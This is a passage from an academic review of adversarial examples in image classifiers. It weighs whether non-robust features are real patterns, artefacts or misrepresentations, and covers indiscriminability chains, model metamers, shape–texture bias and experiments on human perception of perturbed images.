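Wallace's smallest example is harder to explain by useful features. He scattered 32 points on a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, labelled 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Random labels have no general pattern to learn, so the second network had partly recovered the first one's memorised answers. But Wallace tested it on the points the first network had memorised, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new photographs, where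 memorised answers would be little help.

### Perturbations with no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no others. A standard attack changes the pixels step by step to make a network f favour a wrong label t. Nakkiran added ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, trained for the same task from different random starting points, and required each step to keep them on the correct label y. His attack minimises

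L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where x′ is the altered image and L measures how badly a network's output fits a label. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second removes any change that would push the other networks there too.

This attack changed colour values by at most 8/255 and made the target network give the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of attempts also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations. The resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, well below chance, and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible shapes and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

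The same network can therefore make the same mistake for different reasons. A standard attack usually adds a pattern that helps with real photographs, while Nakkiran's attack produces the same wrong label without such a pattern. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing flaws in the networks will therefore not remove every adversarial example. They also use Nakkiran's result against Wallace. If training on any large set of images that matched the first network's outputs were enough to reproduce that network, training on Nakkiran's images should have worked too.

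Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image. After a single pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

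The sensitivity reading explains very little in this case. The network responds to a real change in the pixels, but a black image that is 0.01 lighter contains no pattern that usually goes with white images. The network's response comes from the wrong labels it memorised.

### What kind of thing a non-robust feature is

Nakkiran also thinks the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to be informative. He argues that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all natural images and differs only on other inputs. Every dataset would then have non-robust features, so we would learn nothing about the data by finding one.

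*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes two ways such features can arise, which Buckner calls ensembles and containments. An *ensemble* combines many weak signals into one useful feature. For example, if 10,000 independent signals each favour the correct label only 51% of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every signal slightly can reverse the vote.

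A *containment* mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. For example, a score for "cat" might add the shape of the ears to some pixel pattern that is nearly constant in ordinary photographs. The score predicts cats because of the ears, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the pixel pattern. The score therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its fragile part is unrelated to whether the image shows a cat.

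If every non-robust feature were a containment, perturbations would carry no real information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows containments but say that the shifted-label experiment rules them out as the explanation. If containments were the explanation, perturbing a picture of a bird so that the classifier calls it a "cat" would change only the useless part of the score. The useful part would still match a bird, so a network trained on such pictures with the label "cat" would learn to call birds cats and fail on real photographs. The actual network did not fail. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition does, namely that perturbations can carry some real information about the label.

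### How far the usefulness extends

How much a network learns from perturbations depends on how they were made. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with a standard attack capped at 8/255, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it relied more on visible shapes than on the perturbations. When the cap was instead on the total size of the perturbation, the correct label was more common, at 33.2% to 27.3%. Both correct-label figures are well above chance but lower than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues found. Non-robust features were useful in every version, but networks did not always rely on them more than on visible ones.

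Engstrom and colleagues discuss an experiment, cited by two of their commentators, in which networks learned to classify images from their high-frequency component alone. This component is the fine variation between neighbouring pixels, and it looks meaningless to people. The experiment involved no adversarial perturbation and no earlier network, so the information must have been in the photographs already.

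In all these experiments, the test photographs come from the same collections as the training photographs, so the results can't show whether a pattern belongs to cats or only to the way someone collected and processed pictures of cats. A faint texture in cat fur and a trace of image compression that happened to be more common in the cat pictures would be equally useful on the test, but only the texture would help the classifier recognize cats in photographs from other sources.

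### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

A perturbation computed for one network looks like static, perhaps partly because it contains noise specific to that network. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged this noise out. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture per network, and averaged the 2,700 results.

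The averaged perturbations contained recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People shown only an averaged perturbation and a list of the 20 classes chose the class of the original picture 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations identified 56.0% of the averaged ones and only 5.5% of those from a single network.

The shapes also account for much of the drop in the networks' accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original pictures correctly. When Menn and colleagues applied only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%. The part outside the outline covered a larger area but lowered accuracy only to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

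These perturbations came from attacks designed to produce any wrong label, and the shapes in them are mostly the original object in negative. Adding a negative shark to a picture of a shark reduces the contrast of the features that identify it. The network may therefore stop labelling the picture "shark" because the evidence for a shark is weaker, without detecting a pattern that belongs to something else. People rely on the same outline but still recognize the shark when it fades slightly. In these cases, people and networks use some of the same features, but small changes to those features affect networks more.

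Attacks that aim for a particular label sometimes add visible traits of the new class. When Menn and colleagues altered an image of a Siamese cat to get the label "tiger", the perturbation, averaged across networks, made the cat's fur more orange and its stripes stronger. When they altered an image of a hen to get the label "cock", the crest became larger and redder. This worked for closely related animals. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to make the change, so the perturbations tend to cancel out when averaged.

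Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable traits partly explain why networks could learn from wrongly labelled pictures, but the evidence for this is weak. A negative image of a bird contains no information about what cats look like, and they showed traits of the new class only for pairs of similar classes. Averaging across networks also removes whatever is peculiar to each one, so it can't show everything that a single network responds to.

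### Artefacts

Buckner's artefacts are a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. They come from the processing and can be regular but still misleading.

His closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding together smooth waves of different frequencies. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the approximation overshoots before it settles. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal at that point.

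Whether the overshoot matters depends on how the curve is used. Buckner imagines someone analysing recordings of a heartbeat. The overshoot could help them separate the phases of each beat, but it could cause serious mistakes if they used the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage. Similarly, the Doppler effect lowers the pitch of a train's horn as it passes, but weather forecasters use the effect to estimate speeds.

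Some patterns that people can't see are real properties of the object. Buckner points out that a bird's mating display may depend on a patch of feathers that looks dull to people but vivid to animals with four-colour vision. A network's non-robust features could be properties of the object, like the contrast in the feathers, or artefacts, like the overshoot. High accuracy on test images is compatible with both.

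*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", but only the second seems a sensible prediction, and it is hard to say why. "Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions a time, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have always used it.

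Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features has the same structure. Two features can give the same labels for every natural photograph and different labels for altered ones, just as "green" and "grue" both apply to every green emerald found before t. Accuracy on natural photographs therefore can't show which feature a network should have learned. Buckner compares containments to "grue" for this reason, and suggests treating them as unwanted artefacts because a simpler feature always predicts at least as well.

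The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that people notice green things and not grue things because noticing green things helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust the features that strike them as natural, but no reason to reject the others. Quine expected mature sciences to give up intuitive similarity and keep whatever predicts best. A non-robust feature that predicted well enough could therefore become part of a science even if nobody could ever see it.

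Buckner proposes sorting features by asking up to three questions about each one. Does it reliably predict anything? If so, can people make sense of it? If they can't, is it an artefact, or a pattern in the data that only a non-human system can detect? Ordinary testing shows whether a feature is predictive, and the shifted-label experiments show that some features predict well even though people can't make sense of them. Nobody has settled how many of those are artefacts.

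Buckner recommends analysing the same data with many different methods, because a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Ilyas and colleagues made a start by comparing five kinds of network, but all five are neural networks and could share an artefact. Buckner adds that researchers don't yet know which design choices produce which features, so they don't know what to vary. In a related case, early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to one step in how the networks built up an image, and could then change that step.

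### Concepts that people do not use

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) treats non-robust features as evidence that networks learn concepts of their own. He describes a concept by what someone who has it can do, which is tell fairly well which things it applies to and use it in tasks. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

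A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use their overall shape, which defines them, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in one dataset. Freiesleben concludes that networks use features of all these kinds. He speculates that people don't use most of the useful concepts.

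He offers separate evidence that networks don't rely only on quirks of one dataset. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if everything the network had learned were specific to the first dataset. But this is evidence about a network's features as a whole, and the non-robust ones might contribute little to the new task.

Freiesleben also argues that even if some texture in the altered panda picture looks very "gibbonish" to a classifier, the animal's shape should overrule it, because pandas and gibbons have very different shapes. On this view, the network can be right about the texture and still give it too much weight. A list of the features a network has learned would not show this fault.

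### A real pattern can support a false label

The claim that the pattern is real is not enough to support the sensitivity reading. Suppose a birdwatcher hears what sounds like a buzzard and writes "buzzard" in her notebook, but the call came from a starling imitating a buzzard. She heard the call correctly, and it really has the sound pattern that usually comes from buzzards, so relying on it is normally sensible. Her note is still false, because there was no buzzard.

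A network's early layers may likewise correctly register a pattern that usually goes with gibbons, while a later state, or the label itself, falsely represents a gibbon as present. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments support the first claim but don't settle the second. They rule out the view that the network always responds to meaningless noise, but they are compatible with the weaker misrepresentation reading, on which the pattern is a real sign of gibbons that happens to mislead.

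The results may even support that weaker reading. If the pattern had no connection with gibbons, it would be hard to see why the state it triggers should count as being about gibbons. A reliable connection in ordinary photographs is a better reason to think the state is about gibbons, and so false of the panda.

Defending the network by calling its features "useful" also raises a difficulty. In Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, a feature is useful because it correlates with y, the label that people count as correct. The same y makes "gibbon" the wrong answer for the altered panda. Someone who credits the network with detecting a useful pattern is already judging it by y, and can't drop that standard when the pattern leads to the wrong label. They could instead say that the output "gibbon" means only that a certain pattern is present, which would make the output true. But that is a claim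 about what the label means, and the training experiments don't test it.

Nakkiran's perturbations contain nothing that helps to recognise the class the network names, so the network can't be defended by saying that it detected a real sign of that class. But this doesn't show that the network misrepresents the image. A state that almost anything can trigger may have no definite content, in which case it can't misrepresent anything.

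## When two systems tell different things apart

A network that learns to recognise cats from adversarial perturbations uses patterns that people cannot see. To describe this difference exactly, we need a way to say which inputs a person or a network can tell apart.

### Thresholds, indiscriminable pairs and metamers

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two inputs that a system can detect. To measure it in people, researchers show them many pairs and find the difference they notice at a set rate, such as 75% of the time. The threshold depends on viewing conditions. Someone with ten seconds and good light will notice changes she would miss in a fifth of a second.

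Two inputs are indiscriminable for a system if it cannot tell them apart. Kamberov takes his definition from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, for whom two inputs are indiscriminable to someone at a given time if she cannot then bring to bear the knowledge that they are distinct. So two pictures that differ only in a corner she is not attending to can be indiscriminable to her, even if she would see the difference once someone pointed it out.

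*MAME* describes metamers as physically different inputs that a given system processes as equivalent. For example, a pure yellow light can look exactly like a mixture of red and green light, because both have the same effect on the three kinds of colour-detecting cell in the eye. The two lights are metamers for people but not for a spectrometer, which easily tells them apart because it measures the light at each wavelength.

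For a network, we also have to choose whether to compare labels, full lists of scores, or activity at some internal stage, since two images can share a label while their scores differ. Most trained classifiers give an image exactly the same scores every time, so even a tiny difference between two images' scores is detectable in principle. Nerve cells are noisier. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) proposes that adding noise inside a network makes its responses to a slightly altered image overlap with its responses to the original. Such a network would have a threshold more like a person's, although noise can also make it less accurate.

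Whether two systems have a sensitivity mismatch therefore depends on the viewing conditions and on which response we compare. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial examples as images that are metamers for people but that a network classifies differently. This description fits only the pairs that people cannot tell apart. People see the change to Kamberov's Labrador too, so the mismatch there is in which differences change the label.

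### A chain from panda to gibbon

Kamberov's work shows that a network has not necessarily made a mistake when it gives different labels to two pictures that look identical to people.

He starts from Weber's law, that the smallest change people notice in a quantity such as weight is a fixed fraction of the starting amount. If the fraction is 2%, people cannot tell 100 grams from 101, or 101 from 102, but they can tell 100 from 102. Going from 100 grams to 200 takes about 70 steps of 1%. Anyone who calls the first weight "light" and the last one "heavy" must change labels somewhere between two neighboring weights that feel the same.

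Pictures can form a similar chain. Take a clear photograph of a panda, x₀, and fade it into a clear photograph of a gibbon, x₂₅₅, in 255 equal steps. No colour value changes by more than 1/255 at any step, which is the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, so people are unlikely to notice any single step. Now let L(x) be the label that a classifier gives to x. If it gave the same label to both pictures at every step, then

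L(x₀) = L(x₁) = L(x₂) = … = L(x₂₅₅),

and the panda and the gibbon would have the same label. A classifier that labels the two ends correctly must therefore separate at least one pair that people cannot tell apart. The pictures in the middle look like double exposures, and the classifier may give them a third label, but then its label changes at least twice.

Kamberov proves the general result that if chains of indiscriminable inputs connect everything a classifier might receive, any classifier that uses two or more labels gives different labels to some indiscriminable pair. Such a pair exists at the edge of every label it uses.

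The argument applies to people as well as neural networks. A person who names every picture in the fade must switch names somewhere, between two pictures that look the same to her. Letting her answer "not sure" does not help, because she must then switch from "panda" to "not sure" between two such pictures. If giving different answers to two pictures that look the same were an error in itself, everyone who uses different words for the two ends of a fade like this would make that error.

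The argument also limits what adversarial training can achieve. With the usual CIFAR-10 cap of 8/255, a fade between any two images needs at most 32 steps. If a classifier's label never changed within the cap around any possible image, the classifier would therefore give every image the same label. Engineers avoid this result by requiring a constant label only around the images in their dataset.

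### Boundaries beside clear cases

One reply is that it matters where the label changes. People switch from "panda" to "gibbon" among the double exposures, where either answer is doubtful, while an adversarial example can be almost identical to a clear photograph of a panda.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the evidence for this reply. They changed each colour value in a clear photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range. Depending on the changes, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the result "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile". They stress that attackers can do this to any image, not only ambiguous ones.

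Kamberov measures the perceptual distance between two pictures by counting the steps in the shortest chain of pictures that links them, where people can't tell each picture from the next. An altered picture of a panda that people can't tell from the original is one step away from it, but the nearest picture that would make a person hesitate is many steps away.

This reply shows that the chain argument alone cannot excuse the panda case. Every classifier needs boundaries, but it does not need one there. However, which cases are clear also depends on the system. GoogLeNet gave "gibbon" a score of 99.3%, so by its own scores the altered panda was not borderline. The reply therefore identifies another mismatch between people and the network, over which cases are clear. To conclude that the network is wrong, we must also assume that people are right about the cases that are clear to them. That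 is easy to accept for a photograph of a panda, but the animal is a panda regardless of how clear the picture looks.

### Kamberov's hypersensitive classifiers

Kamberov uses the term *adversarial Doppelgängers* for inputs that people cannot tell apart but a classifier labels differently. In one of his examples, most people cannot tell two pictures of a cat apart, but the classifier MobileNetV2 labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". He calls a classifier *regular* if it always gives the same label to inputs that people cannot tell apart, and a classification problem *well defined* if some regular classifier uses all of the problem's labels.

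The chain argument shows that many problems are not well defined. A problem is well defined only if its inputs fall into at least as many groups as there are labels, with no chain from one group to another. For example, sorting weights is well defined if every weight is close to either one gram or one kilogram.

Even then, what people can discriminate does not determine which label is correct. With four separate groups and two labels, there are seven ways to divide the groups without separating two inputs that people can't tell apart. Kamberov therefore chooses one regular classifier, Ω, as the standard and counts another classifier's label as a mistake if it differs from Ω's.

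A classifier is *hypersensitive* if all its mistakes are adversarial Doppelgängers, meaning that for every input it gets wrong, there is another that people cannot tell from it and that the classifier labels differently. Kamberov proves that every sufficiently accurate classifier is either perfect or hypersensitive if the problem is well defined and if, for any given input, the inputs people cannot tell from it have a total probability above some fixed positive minimum.

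"Sufficiently accurate" has an exact meaning here. For each input, divide the probability of its whole class by the probability of the inputs that are indiscriminable from it, and let k be the largest such ratio. The classifier must correctly label more than

1 − 1/k

of each class. For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, and each input's lookalikes have a total probability of 0.01. Then k is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the classifier must get more than 98% of each class right.

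This works because an input that the classifier gets wrong belongs to the same class as all its lookalikes, since Ω never separates them. If the classifier had mislabelled them all, it would have got at least 2% of the class wrong. It got less than 2% wrong, so it labelled at least one lookalike correctly, and people cannot tell that lookalike from the misclassified input.

For a hypersensitive classifier, removing adversarial Doppelgängers is the same task as improving accuracy, so there is no trade-off between them. Kamberov allows that there may be a trade-off for classifiers of middling accuracy, or when some inputs have lookalikes of negligible probability.

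Photographs may well fall under the second exception. If a photograph's lookalikes made up only a millionth of the inputs in the two-class example, the required accuracy would rise to 99.9998%. The theorem also does not apply to collections that include the whole fade from panda to gibbon, because the problem is then not well defined. The theorem describes a possible kind of classifier but does not show that GoogLeNet is one. Calling a classifier "hypersensitive" does not excuse its mistakes, because Ω gives both members of an indiscriminable pair the same label, and a classifier that gives them different labels has mislabelled at least one.

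### Changes that people see and networks do not

Classifiers can also miss differences that people notice. A system is *invariant* to a change if its response stays the same. Some invariance is useful, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks are also invariant to changes that turn one object into another.

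Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that they could run backwards. For each image, it produces 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class, and a long list of other numbers that do not affect the label. Together, these are enough to reconstruct the image exactly. They combined the scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked much like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

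The network was about as accurate as two standard networks, getting 29.5% of ImageNet test images wrong compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced nearly the same effect in ResNet152, which can't be run backwards, by searching for images with matching scores.

They blame the usual training objective, which does not require a network to use more information than it needs to predict the label. To test this, they added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. A standard network learned to label these images without errors. When the researchers left the pixel out of the test images, the standard network's error rate was 73.8%. The reversible network's error rate was 57.1%, and it fell to 34.7% when they changed the training to discourage the network from leaving information about the digit in the numbers it did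 not use.

Jacobsen and colleagues found the same fault in a network trained on a version of Gilmer and colleagues' two-spheres task, with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

The same mistake can count as too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which images we compare. Suppose an image looks like a dog to people, but a network gives it the same scores as a photograph of a boat. If we compare the image with the boat photograph, the network is too invariant, because it ignores a change that people see. If we compare it with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which the network labels correctly, the network is too sensitive, because it changes its label when people would not.

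### Model metamers

Jacobsen and colleagues presented these results mainly as example images. Feather and colleagues measured how well people recognise images that a network treats as equivalent. They recorded the network's activity at one internal stage as it processed a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of an image of random static, in 24,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on, so their activity nearly matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. Feather and colleagues call the adjusted image a *model metamer*.

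Feather and colleagues made these images from 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, such as bears, boats and chairs. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of static, and chose one of the 16 categories. They were tested on metamers from ten standard image classifiers, with about 20 people for each group of five classifiers.

People recognised metamers from the early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition declined at later stages, and for the latest it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. People had recognised 88.8% of ordinary photographs in an earlier laboratory test of the same task, and the online participants did at least as well. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, but the networks gave them the same labels as the originals. They resemble fooling images, except that the network's internal activity, as well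 as its label, matches what a real photograph produces.

Feather and colleagues tested whether people would put the metamer and the photograph in the same category. Requiring the two to look identical would have been unfair, because people can use many details to tell pictures apart, while these networks learn to do one task. The networks failed even the easier test. Networks trained without labels and two speech-recognition networks gave similar results.

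Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as ordinary photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant). A network can therefore become less sensitive to changes that people don't notice while remaining insensitive to some that they do.

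Other networks also generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks tested, metamers that people found hard to recognise were usually hard for other networks too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that images made to match several networks at once can be recognisable, even at late stages. A single network therefore ignores many differences that other networks detect.

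This limits how far the sensitivity reading applies. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which suggests that the networks rely on some of the same useful patterns. But networks mostly don't share the invariances behind model metamers, so these are harder to explain as a common, non-human way of responding to the same objects.

Individual people might also have invariances peculiar to them. Nobody can check this with the method used on networks, because it requires detailed access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. This suggests that people could lack them, but it isn't direct evidence that they do.

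### Texture and shape

Some mismatches involve features that anyone can see. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Wichmann and Geirhos report that people almost always chose the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet chose the texture 57.1% to 82.8% of the time, depending on their design. Researchers usually summarise the results as

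shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where the two counts are the pictures that a system labels by shape and by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) puts the human figure at about 95%.

Later research casts doubt on how much this test shows about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose shape. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the background texture raised networks' scores about as much as training them on pictures with altered textures.

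The formula also doesn't show how often a system recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they let standard networks choose from all their labels, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of the answers matched neither.

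Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. An older version of ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small-scale outlines. After the shuffling, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs very confidently, so the figures may differ for harder pictures.

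These results suggest that, by human standards, the older networks relied too heavily on small-scale shape, not texture, and that much of the gap comes from training. Burgert and colleagues found the closest match to people among networks trained on images and text. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on how human vision develops produces a similar shift towards shape.

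But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that training with language moves them towards shape. Its test also relies on conflicting cues, so some of the same doubts may apply. Reliance on texture can't explain the model metamers. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained to rely less on texture, and people found the metamers from those networks just as hard to recognise.

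### Why a mismatch does not show who is wrong

Shown a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people answer "cat" and many networks answer "elephant". Neither need be wrong, because the picture has no correct label until someone decides whether the task is about shape or texture. In other tasks, relying on texture may be sensible. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than networks trained on ordinary photographs, which relied mainly on shape.

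Jacobsen and colleagues define "too invariant" and "too sensitive" in a way that explicitly requires a standard. Their standard is an "oracle", which can be a person or any other source of correct labels. They write o(x) for the oracle's label for an image x, and D(x) for the classifier's. A classifier is too invariant if, for some other image x*, o(x) ≠ o(x*) while D(x) = D(x*). It is too sensitive, in their sense, if D changes between x and x* while o does not.

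We could swap the two roles in these formulas without changing the mismatch between the systems. If GoogLeNet were the oracle and a person were the classifier, the altered panda would show that people are too invariant, because they keep saying "panda" after the correct label has changed to "gibbon". That conclusion is absurd, but only because we already know that the picture shows a panda.

The right standard depends on the question. Feather and colleagues wanted to know whether networks are good models of human perception, so they counted any mismatch in the test against the network. For Jacobsen and colleagues' spheres, the radius determined the correct answer. The standard is less clear for a photograph of a panda, because we could judge the network's answer by the animal in front of the camera, by how people labelled the training images, or by the network's intended use.

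## Whether people respond to the same changes

Asking people to name what they see is a poor way to find out whether they respond to the same changes as networks. People who look at the altered photograph still call it a panda, but they could be picking up something gibbon-like in it and saying "panda" because the panda is far more obvious.

### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to this problem the distinction linguists make between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is only a failure of performance. An English speaker who can't understand Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

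Psychologists use this distinction to compare minds of different kinds. Babies drop their toys without seeming to consider that they will fall, which might suggest that babies know nothing about gravity. But in experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Careful tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may be physically unable to pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

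Firestone calls a comparison between people and machines "species-fair" if it allows for the limits that each works under. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or give each its own version of the task. For example, one apparent difference between people and networks depended on how researchers selected the test images. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, which had been selected using people. When another team used networks to select the patches, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

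### What the screen and the eye remove

Firestone points out that a perturbation too small for an 8-bit picture to record, like the one added to the panda image, does not appear on an ordinary screen, so people looking at the picture have no perturbation to resist.

Larger perturbations reach the screen, but people don't see all of their detail. Human vision is sharpest in about the central five degrees of the visual field, roughly three fingers' width at arm's length, and gets steadily blurrier further out, while networks receive the whole image at the same sharpness. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) doubt that people could see a gibbon in the panda picture even if they had to choose between labels, and suggest that this may have more to do with the limits of the eye than with how people classify objects. If so, the mismatch resembles the one between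 tetrachromats and other people, and it doesn't make either side wrong.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, give two reasons to doubt that the limits of eyesight are the main explanation for why people and networks label these images differently. First, the same program can produce one image that people label as the network does and another that they don't, and there is no reason to think that the network relies on invisible detail only in the second. Second, other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. Dujmović et al. conclude that networks often rely on features that people can see but ignore.

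### Brief glimpses of perturbed photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited both the networks and the people. They gave ten image classifiers a first stage that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, more strongly towards the edges, and then searched for perturbations that would fool all ten together. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual cap for CIFAR-10, so people could see them.

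Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then chose between "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage". With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect is easier to measure. A brief exposure also gives the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which these networks don't have.

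People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on the originals. The perturbations might have caused this by hiding useful details, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. Flipping a perturbation kept its overall strength and texture but broke its alignment with the picture, and the flipped perturbations changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was flipped, although the evidence for this was weaker for spiders and snakes.

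The most informative test gave people no correct option. For example, they had to answer "cat" or "dog" for an image of an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people chose the targeted label more often than chance. Poorer image quality can't explain this, because an unclear aeroplane looks no more like a dog than like a cat.

The effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues note that human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same number of participants, the same perturbation size and apparently the same classes, so it is probably not an independent replication. In that experiment, turning the perturbation the right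 way up raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

Veerabadran and colleagues also gave a separate group of people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs. This group got 13.5% wrong when the perturbation was the right way up and 8.9% wrong when it was upside down. The perturbation may therefore cover parts of the animal that people need to see, which would explain some of the effect in the timed test too.

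### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations as small as those researchers use against networks, capped at 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like a particular kind of object. Because the photograph was the same, only the perturbations could systematically favour one version.

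The researchers ran three versions of this test, with nearly 400 people in each. In one, both pictures showed a cat, for example, and the perturbations made networks either more or less confident that it was a cat. People tended to choose the picture that networks more confidently classified as a cat, but they might have just preferred a sharper picture. In another version, the researchers compared a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same overall statistics. People again tended to choose the picture that networks scored higher, which was the one with the unmirrored perturbation. That perturbation also distorted the picture more visibly, although a control experiment suggested that people weren't choosing on that basis.

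The remaining version avoids both problems. The researchers perturbed one copy of a photograph (of an omelette, for example) towards "cat" and another towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked people which copy looked more like a cat, and in others they asked the same people which looked more like a truck. The answers changed with the question, whereas a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures would have led people to make the same choice each time. The test's weakness is that its question is strange, and people may interpret it in different ways.

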